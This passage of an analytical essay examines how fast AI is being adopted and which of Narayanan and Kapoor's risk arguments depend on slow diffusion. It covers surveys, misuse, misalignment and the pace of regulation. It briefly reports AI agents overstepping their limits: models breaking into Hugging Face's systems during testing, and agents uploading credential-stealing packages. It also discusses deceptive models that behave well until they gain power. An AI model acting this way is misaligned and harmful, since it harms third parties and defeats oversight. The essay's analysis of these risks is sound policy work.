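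| 17.5% and just under 22.5%, eight months apart | Early 2029 | Late 2033 |
| Just under 18.5% and 21.5%, eight months apart | Early 2031 | Late 2038 |
| 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 21.8% in late July 2026 | August 2029 | Late 2034 |
| 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026 | End of 2028 | Spring 2033 |

Rounding alone moves the 90% date by about five years. Ten more weeks of data move the 50% date forward by about eight months, compared with the unrounded July result. Individual surveys are also noisy. A curve that ends at the October value and starts in late January 2026, when 18.9% of firms used AI, reaches 50% in January 2029. If it starts two weeks later, when the result was 17.5%, it reaches 50% in June 2028.

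The curve also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that most firms without AI say it does not apply to their operations. If only 60% of firms ever had a use for it, a curve through 18% and 22% would reach 50% in spring 2031 and would never reach 90%. However, firms that see no use for AI today may change their minds as products improve. Firms' own plans may predict the next few months better than any curve. In the Census working paper, firms' answers from around the end of 2025 implied that 22% would use AI within six months, and the result for late July 2026 was 21.8%.

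Even a perfect forecast of this number would be a poor measure of how deeply AI had changed the economy. A plumber who asked a chatbot to word one advertisement in the past two weeks counts as a user, and so does an insurer that has rebuilt its whole claims department around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and that 66% used it only to help workers with tasks, not to replace workers.

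The gap between using AI and reorganising around it is especially clear among small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 people who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme for business owners. The survey found that 86% of their businesses used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the owners using AI, 74% had no formal policy on how employees should use it. People who enrol in a business course are unlikely to be typical owners, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about small firms in general. Still, few had fully integrated AI even in a group this keen to try it.

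The logistic curve estimates when most firms will have started using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the reorganisation of work to take decades, and they could still be right if most firms are using AI by 2030.

### Use in consequential tasks

Bick and colleagues' working paper comes closest to measuring what people use AI for across the whole economy. They asked nearly 14,000 US workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks according to a government database, and asked which tasks they performed and which they regularly used generative AI for. The survey misses less important tasks and AI features that workers don't notice, so the researchers treat their estimates of use as a lower bound.

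Adoption of generative AI has been described as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate, at 61.3%. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly all workers use it, but they use it for different tasks.

Generative AI use is very low in hands-on medical care. Only 10.4% of licensed practical nurses used it, and nobody in the sample reported using it to take biological specimens or help with medical procedures. This is partly because a chatbot cannot do physical tasks such as drawing blood. Medical secretaries are a better test of whether caution limits adoption, because they mostly work with text. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that only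 16.8% of them used AI, although a standard measure of what AI could do in their job predicted 61%. Adoption was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance. The researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which are among the limits on the speed of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Outside medicine, the evidence of cautious adoption is weaker. About 80% of personal financial advisers and of chief executives used generative AI at work, and workers used it more than predicted to research laws and legal precedents. These people make decisions that can cause others to lose their savings, their jobs or a court case. The survey doesn't show whether they let AI influence those decisions or used it only for minor tasks such as editing emails, a distinction that matters a great deal for the claim that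 consequential uses spread slowly.

People may also come to use AI more without any new invention. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people learn where it helps and then apply it elsewhere. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that learning takes time, but six months is short compared with the decades they expect reorganisation to take.

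### Effects on earnings and jobs

Bick and colleagues use a formula to connect adoption with productivity. The percentage gain in productivity for the whole economy is the sum, over all tasks, of ω × a × g, where ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. If a task makes up 5% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes those users 25% more productive, the economy gains 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.5%. Adoption can therefore rise quickly without raising productivity much if people use AI for minor tasks or gain little from it.

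Company surveys fit this pattern. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share whose companies were using AI agents widely, not just testing them, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Across all companies, 37% of respondents said AI had any effect on their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before, although 80% said AI had improved their own productivity.

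The 37% includes companies reporting any effect on profit, however small, so it would not change if one of those companies tripled its gain. But the share of companies that attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant was also flat, at about 6%. Companies may not have reorganised their work enough to profit from AI yet, as was the case for factory owners when they first installed electric motors. They may also have passed their savings on to customers, in which case profits would understate the benefit.

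Most employers have seen little change in jobs. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In the Census working paper, 2% of firms reported job cuts related to AI. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey quoted in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*, more than 60% of service firms in the bank's region used AI in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. Only 4% of service firms in that survey had laid off workers because of AI, according to the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

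Executives expect larger effects soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Such predictions deserve some scepticism, because in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction a year later.

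Evidence on young workers is more worrying, but mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Layoff surveys could miss this effect, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. Exposure is also hard to measure. Some studies, including work by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, estimate it from records of chatbot conversations. Bick and colleagues think such estimates are probably inaccurate because the records rarely show a user's occupation. If AI caused the gap, some effects on jobs arrived well before most firms reorganised their work.

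### The dispute over rapid adoption

Scott Alexander, a doctor and a member of the AI 2027 team, argued in July 2025 that adoption was already fast. In the AI Futures Project's reply to the normal-technology essay, he cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. He also cited surveys in which 62% of programmers used AI tools and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He predicted that all these figures would only go up.

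Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers combine very different kinds of use. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. This is far below Alexander's 76%, probably in part because the definitions differ. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a drug's side effects could count as using it for a clinical decision without asking for a diagnosis. The lower figure is the better evidence about diagnosis, but it dates from 2024 and cannot show how doctors use the much better models of 2026.

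"AI as Normal Technology" also criticizes a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than earlier online services. The paper points out that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until other people joined, that Spotify was initially invitation-only, and that Netflix required a subscription and had a limited catalogue. It adds that two months is too short for people to change how they work. Both are good reasons to ignore the chart. The paper also argues that growth slowed once curious early users had tried ChatGPT, since it apparently had only 200 million users a year later. But ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so that slowdown no longer looks like evidence of a lasting limit.

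"Thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their reply that almost a year after OpenAI added these models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use a thinking model, even though most users had not learned anything new or changed their habits. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that products matter as much as models, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with a single design decision.

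Alexander's figures for professionals, the surveys of adults and the number of ChatGPT users support his claim that AI has reached people unusually fast. Hours of use, the small number of business functions using AI and the flat results for profits support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most work has not yet changed much. For consequential tasks, the evidence from medicine mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the widespread use of AI by executives and financial advisers makes Alexander's view more plausible.

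Alexander also questions whether hours of use are the right measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he writes, yet the company has transformed shopping. He mentions press reports that the Trump administration may have used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025, which the government denied. Whether or not the reports are true, a single chatbot session would have been enough to produce the rates. Hours are a sensible measure of how much of the economy's ordinary work has changed, but they can badly understate AI's importance when a few people use it for decisions that affect millions.

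## Which conclusions about risk rest on slow diffusion?

Slow diffusion cannot reduce every risk equally, because a technology that spreads slowly can still do great harm through a few users. In Part III of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic harms such as inequality. They rarely list their premises, so identifying which arguments depend on slow diffusion takes some interpretation.

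### Accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that build and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to give these companies enough reason to do so in many cases, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They want safety regulation where market forces are not enough. They also say engineers have many ways to control a system without reviewing its every decision. A circuit breaker, for example, stops a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They conclude that society can handle AI accidents much as it handles accidents with other technologies.

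None of these premises is about diffusion, but regulators often notice a gap only after an accident. One of the essay's examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. It led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. Learning from accidents is tolerable if the early ones are small, and slow diffusion helps to keep them small. If 5,000 hospitals rather than 50 have adopted a diagnostic tool by the time a fault appears, the fault can harm about a hundred times as many patients. Fast diffusion would therefore weaken the conclusion about accidents without refuting it.

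### Arms races

In an AI arms race, competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight because they fear losing to less careful rivals. For companies, the argument has three premises:

1. Companies neglect safety when other people bear the costs.
2. Regulation can make companies bear those costs, which ends the race.
3. Regulators can act in time, because companies do not adopt AI rapidly for consequential tasks.

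Historical examples support the claims about costs and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite races to the bottom on safety in the American steamboat, meatpacking and mining industries, and say that such races end once regulation makes companies pay for poor safety. They also cite self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, while Waymo became the market leader.

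The claim about timing is the claim that diffusion is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators might intervene too late if adoption were rapid, but say they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation applies. They call the adoption rate a key metric to track. Their conclusion that ordinary regulation of each sector can deal with arms races therefore depends on slow diffusion. Their reply is less secure now than it was in April 2025, given how many executives and financial advisers use generative AI at work.

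Slow diffusion may also not be enough for regulation to keep up with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators have been slow to act on social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They add that slow regulation would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does today.

*AI as Normal Technology* treats races between countries as less of a concern, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. It compares AI to nuclear power, which produced no arms race and provoked a strong public backlash in many countries. It adds that the United States and China have competed to build models but have not rushed to adopt AI carelessly. However, it also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. According to the summary of his work in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), past shifts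 in power between leading countries depended on which country could spread a new technology through its economy, not on which one invented it. A government that believed this would have a reason to hurry adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need deeper study. This is a large exclusion, since the argument that accidents are a local problem does not apply to weapons, which mainly harm other countries. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that nuclear weapons did produce an arms race. Their conclusion therefore covers only competition between companies and between civilian economies.

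### Misuse

The argument about people who deliberately use AI to cause harm is different:

1. A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on context it does not have.
2. Defences against an attack can work whether or not the attacker used AI.
3. AI often helps defenders more than attackers.

A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, which means tricking someone into revealing a password. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a phishing email whoever wrote it. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should strengthen such defences instead of restricting models.

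This conclusion depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Slow diffusion does not hold back attackers. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt the technology. One person with a laptop could start on the day a company releases a model.

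Slow diffusion can make misuse more dangerous, because many defenders are organisations, which can be slow to adopt AI. A hospital that wants to use AI to find weaknesses in its network has to choose a tool, approve it, connect it to old equipment, and install repairs without interrupting treatment. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that giving defenders access to powerful AI often shifts the advantage to them, but defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. They recognise the problem, since they want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on AI spreading quickly among the kinds of organisation they expect to adopt it slowly. The two positions are compatible if a few large software companies make most of the repairs, although their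 customers still have to install them.

### Misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to settle the question. Their comparison is with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The argument against treating misalignment as an urgent threat has four premises:

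1. Organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones.
2. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail in the minor tasks.
3. Developers can detect a system that only pretends to be aligned.
4. Good security and human control limit the damage if a misaligned system gets through.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a hypothetical robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

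The claim that systems earn trust in minor tasks before they are given important ones is about the order of events, not their speed. But slow diffusion can make the early tests more informative. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A firm that tries it on 100 minor tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem, but after 30,000 tasks the chance is about 95%. A slow rollout gives people time to run that many trials, but a thousand firms could also do it in a week if each ran 30 tasks and they shared the results. The argument depends on observing many trials before the stakes rise, and slow diffusion is only one way to do that.

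If an AI system behaved well until it had real power, no number of minor tasks would expose it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, which gives them an advantage over it, and they can use other AI systems to help detect deception. Whether these methods work depends on the quality of the research, not on how slowly AI spreads.

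Narayanan and Kapoor describe the gradual growth of trust as a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology. This reasonably describes a cautious customer, but the developer uses a new model before any customer does. For example, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien report in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them.

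### Systemic harms

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that systemic harms matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. The harms they list include job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They argue that these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests. Their historical example is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation.

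Slow diffusion gives governments time to train workers and strengthen welfare systems, but it does not change the interests that produce harm. People suffered during the Industrial Revolution even though it took generations. Gradual harm can also be harder to notice and to blame on anyone, as the dispute over social media suggests.

Some researchers think slow harms could add up to a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden takeover by AI from an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller threats gradually weaken society until it collapses. Narayanan and Kapoor say their concern is roughly similar, but her account relies more on attackers such as hackers, and they do not expect systemic harms to threaten human existence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also judges them rather unlikely. Slow diffusion cannot justify this optimism,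 because the scenarios already assume that change is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor would need another argument, which their essay does not develop.

### The five arguments compared

| Risk | Main support for the conclusion | Role of slow diffusion | If AI spread fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Companies' incentives, regulation and control methods | Keeps early accidents small enough to learn from | The conclusion would be weaker |
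| Arms races | Regulation that makes companies pay for poor safety | Load-bearing, because regulators need time | The conclusion would fail unless regulators also became faster |
| Misuse | Defences against attacks, and AI tools for defenders | Does not delay attackers, but can delay defenders | The result would depend on how quickly defenders adopted AI |
| Misalignment | Trust earned in minor tasks, detection of deception, human control | Allows more trials before the stakes rise | The conclusion would hold only if organisations still tested systems in stages |
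| Systemic harms | The history of earlier technologies | Gives governments time to respond | The harms would be more urgent |

Only the conclusion about arms races requires slow diffusion. Slow diffusion also supports the conclusions about accidents and misalignment, but it has little to do with the argument about misuse.

This largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's own account. In September 2025 they called their economic and safety arguments "largely different". Their economic argument is that better models will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Their safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that such control does not seem particularly hard. They wrote that a reader can coherently accept one argument without the other. In the May 2026 reply, they said that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion and their argument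 about misuse on the offence-defence balance.

That statement is accurate, but it covers only misuse, and the earlier word "largely" leaves room for arms races. Narayanan has also combined the two arguments. In his 2026 Persuasion interview, after mentioning predictions of mass unemployment and existential threats, he said that many bottlenecks stand between greater AI capability and such effects, "both good and bad", and that he expects the effects over decades. Ohm's Jotwell review similarly treats the slow timeline as the first of two replies to predictions of catastrophe. A remark in a condensed interview should not outweigh a careful written statement, but this one shows how easily a forecast about the economy can become reassurance about danger.

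### Risks that begin before diffusion

The restated thesis of September 2025 makes this confusion easier, because it places risks at deployment. A reader who also believes that AI spreads slowly might reason as follows:

1. Risks arise when people deploy AI.
2. AI will take decades to diffuse.
3. Society therefore has decades to prepare for the risks.

The conclusion does not follow, because the argument confuses diffusion with deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider almost instant. They never state the argument in this form, but they also do not explain which risks begin at deployment and which grow with diffusion.

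"Deployment" can mean releasing a general model to millions of people or putting a system to work in one hospital. A release can take an afternoon, whereas a hospital needs approval, testing and staff training before it lets AI influence treatment. Slow diffusion gives society time to prepare for risks that arise in the hospital, such as medical accidents, but not for risks that begin with a release, such as misuse, or during the developer's own tests.

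Suppose that in January a company releases a model that can find serious flaws in common software. Attackers start using it in February, the software's makers repair the flaws by June, and most hospitals have installed the repairs by the following January. AI then takes another 20 years to change how hospitals work. The forecast of slow diffusion would be correct, but hospitals would still have been exposed to attack for most of a year.

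### How much a premise can cover

Strong evidence for slow diffusion does not offset the risks it doesn't address. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% probability if nothing blocks it, and someone is 80% confident in a premise that would block some or all of them.

If the premise is false, all five routes stay open, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. If the premise is true and blocks every route, the probability is zero. The total risk is then:

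0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 22.6% = 4.5%

Now suppose that the premise would block only three routes. Even if it is true, two routes stay open, with a combined probability of 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75%. The total becomes:

0.8 × 9.75% + 0.2 × 22.6% = 12.3%

The total risk is 12.3%, nearly three times the 4.5% that would remain if the premise blocked all five routes, although confidence in the premise is the same in both cases. Complete certainty in the premise would reduce the risk only to 9.75%, still more than twice 4.5%. A premise that blocked all five routes would give the same 12.3% total if confidence in it were only about 46%.

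Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of AI existential risk estimates in policy. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) discusses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 12% or more.

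Track records also cannot show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports one below 1%. This forecaster would greatly exaggerate very rare dangers, yet under one standard scoring rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster was better. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number based on personal judgement does not provide one.

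These are good reasons not to treat 12.3% as an estimate. But the comparison does not depend on the numbers. A premise that blocks three of the five routes leaves more danger than one that blocks all five, as long as the remaining routes carry some risk and the premise has some chance of being true. Analysts can also describe uncertainty without probabilities, as Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*.

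The objection to probabilities also limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can claim. In the 2024 essay, they wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied in the comments that people who cannot estimate a risk also cannot be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That may be a sound principle of government, but it does not make the remaining routes to catastrophe less likely.

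## Would institutions keep up if AI spread fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor want the regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines to oversee the AI in them too. Sector regulation like this is their remedy for arms races between companies and part of their remedy for accidents. If AI entered many consequential tasks within a few years, regulators would need to act that quickly, or already have powers that made speed unnecessary, for sector regulation to work.

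### Making companies pay for unsafe products

Companies tend to neglect safety when other people pay for the accidents. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping some tests, but skipping them adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the public $1 billion. The tests would prevent $50 million in expected damage, but a company that pays for none of the damage still saves money by skipping them. Testing becomes cheaper once the company expects to pay for more than a fifth of the damage. If its rivals expect the same, competition no longer pushes any of them to skip the tests.

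In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that races in which companies compete at the expense of safety are extremely common, citing fire safety in garment factories and early aviation among their examples. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a product is, so a careful company gets little reward. Governments can respond by setting standards and inspecting companies, making them liable for harm, or requiring labels and certificates that tell buyers which products are safe.

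Self-driving cars are the essay's main modern example. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla. Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Federal, state and local authorities set standards, collected evidence and could take away a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played a small but helpful role, and they believe that safety records caused much of the difference in the companies' commercial success.

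Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than their attitude to safety. Regulation also looks more important than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since their best evidence that poor safety hurt Cruise is that a regulator revoked its licence. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, which gave regulators time to act, so they are weak evidence about what regulators would do without that time.

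Aviation is a more encouraging example. Regulators have held AI in aircraft to the existing safety standards rather than lowering them to promote adoption. Because these standards predate the AI, a manufacturer that trained a new model every month would still have to show that each one met them.

Automated trading had already spread through the markets when prices collapsed in the 2010 Flash Crash, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers only afterwards. But they already had authority over the exchanges, and the failure was sudden and obvious. A slower or less visible failure might not have led to any new rule.

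Social media is the essay's example of regulation failing to keep up. The recommendation algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies have arguably paid too little attention to their safety. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about which social problems recommendation algorithms have caused. A company that expects to pay for only 2% of the damage it does would skip the tests in the example above, even if the written law is strict.

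Transport regulators have also had more than a century to work out what to expect from manufacturers. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some future uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media. They sensibly recommend gathering evidence and developing norms early for uses that resemble social media, but both take time.

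### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is that traditional regulation cannot keep up with technology. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the scholars Marchant and Stevens that governments cannot rely much on assessing AI's risks in advance, because those risks are hard to identify before deployment. Regulators therefore have to learn from how AI products are used. If use of a product grows fast, the evidence may arrive only after millions of people depend on it.

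The essay's treatment of regulation is partly circular. Safety rules are one reason AI spreads slowly in consequential tasks, but regulators need slow adoption to have time to make those rules.

The circularity matters little where companies need permission to sell a product. A company cannot lawfully sell a new medical device that requires approval until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the device rather than falling behind it. Where nobody needs permission, as with a general chatbot that answers questions about tax or divorce, rules have to catch up with a product already in use, and something other than regulation has to slow its adoption.

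Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI would spread slowly even without regulation, because developers have to learn from real use. If so, institutions would have time to adapt without first having to slow AI's spread themselves. But the evidence dates from 2025, and it doesn't help regulators in a sector where adoption turns out to be fast.

Regulation can also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the ESIGN Act of 2000, a US law that made electronic signatures legally valid and helped people trust online transactions. They also say that clear rules from the Federal Aviation Administration in 2016 led to a rapid rise in the use of small drones. If a government settles how the law applies to AI, people may hesitate less to adopt it, leaving other regulators less time to adapt.

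### How long AI laws take

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow a major new law can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final version appeared in July 2024. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, lists the stages since then. Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The most demanding rules, for high-risk systems, were due to apply from August 2026.

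The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first substantive amendment to the Act. The EU published it on 24 July, only nine days before the old deadline, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The first of these dates is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

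Much of the recent delay comes from technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Legislators can thus finish a law long before the standards for complying with it are ready.

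Another postponement looks less likely. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) points out that the EU chose fixed dates and did not link them to the standards. It also describes an exemption that matters a great deal if AI spreads fast. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design is significantly changed afterwards. Stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment tool that most large employers bought in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. But many AI products change often and may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

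A law can also be passed in time and still not fit the technology. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but kept a definition of "serious incident" they had written for AI systems with a specific purpose. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 damaged no physical objects, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it.

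OpenAI did report that attack to European regulators. But it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of new packages to a public software registry, including some that tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but they do not bind companies or courts. LawAI found a similar gap in California's law on advanced AI, where three of the four categories of reportable incident require physical harm or very large damage. California has since ordered officials to propose a better definition, which is the kind of learning from accidents that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

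American states have moved faster than the EU, but with narrower laws. Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits beginning a year later. On 30 November 2026, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still gave 1 January as the effective date.

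The penalties in Illinois may be too small to change what companies do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The company in the earlier example would still save money by skipping $10 million of tests. In the EU, a company that breaks the bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. However, the Illinois penalties come on top of any compensation a court awards to victims.

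Governments can also weaken a law before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging it in court, the state's governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Some of these requirements may have been poorly designed, but regulators cannot learn that from experience if the rules never take effect.

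The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to CBS News (*With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal regulation*). In late November, one of the two sponsors of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, was preparing a stricter version, which her Republican co-author had not yet accepted (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so the prospects for a law may change.

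### Narayanan and Kapoor on weak government

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is poorly equipped for this work. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have "hobbled" American state capacity, the government's ability to make decisions and carry them out. They add that the federal government is not known for being good at funding programmes, coordinating agencies and spreading information quickly. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the AI debate support.

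This passage explains why governments have invested so little in resilience, so it isn't a judgment of every regulator. Aviation authorities, for example, keep their engineers, inspectors and power to ground aircraft even when Congress is deadlocked. But new kinds of AI products often won't clearly be the responsibility of any existing agency, and someone then has to pass a law or assign the task. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about arms races relies on government being able to do this in time.

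Their 2025 essay cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who criticises government agencies for a "procedure fetish" that makes them slow and may cost them public trust. The essay gives heavy procedure as one reason governments adopt AI too slowly. The same procedure also slows rule-making, so government departments may be both cautious users of AI and late in regulating everyone else's use of it.

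Narayanan and Kapoor note that state legislatures introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. This is good evidence of interest, but it shows little about whether anyone can enforce the laws.

### How much use would come before the rules

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of diffusion matters. Suppose lawmakers propose a rule when 10% of the organisations in a sector use AI for some consequential task, and use then follows a logistic curve. Let T be the number of years that use takes to rise from 10% to 90%. After t years, the share of organisations using AI is:

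p = 1 / (1 + 9^(1 − 2t/T))

At t = 0 this gives 1/10, and at t = T it gives 9/10. If a rule takes 6.7 years and T is 10 years, the exponent is 1 − 1.34 = −0.34. Since 9^(−0.34) is about 0.47, use has reached 1/1.47, or 68%, when the rule applies.

The same calculation works for other rules. The period starts with the proposal of the AI Act, except for the rules on general-purpose models, where it starts with ChatGPT's release, and the Illinois audits, where it starts with the governor's signature.

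| Rule | Years until it applies | Use by then if T is 30 years | If T is 10 years | If T is 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules for AI in products | 7.3 | 25% | 74% | 99% |
| EU high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment | 6.7 | 23% | 68% | 98% |
| EU bans on certain practices | 3.8 | 16% | 37% | 76% |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2.7 | 14% | 27% | 54% |
| Illinois audits | 1.5 | 12% | 18% | 29% |

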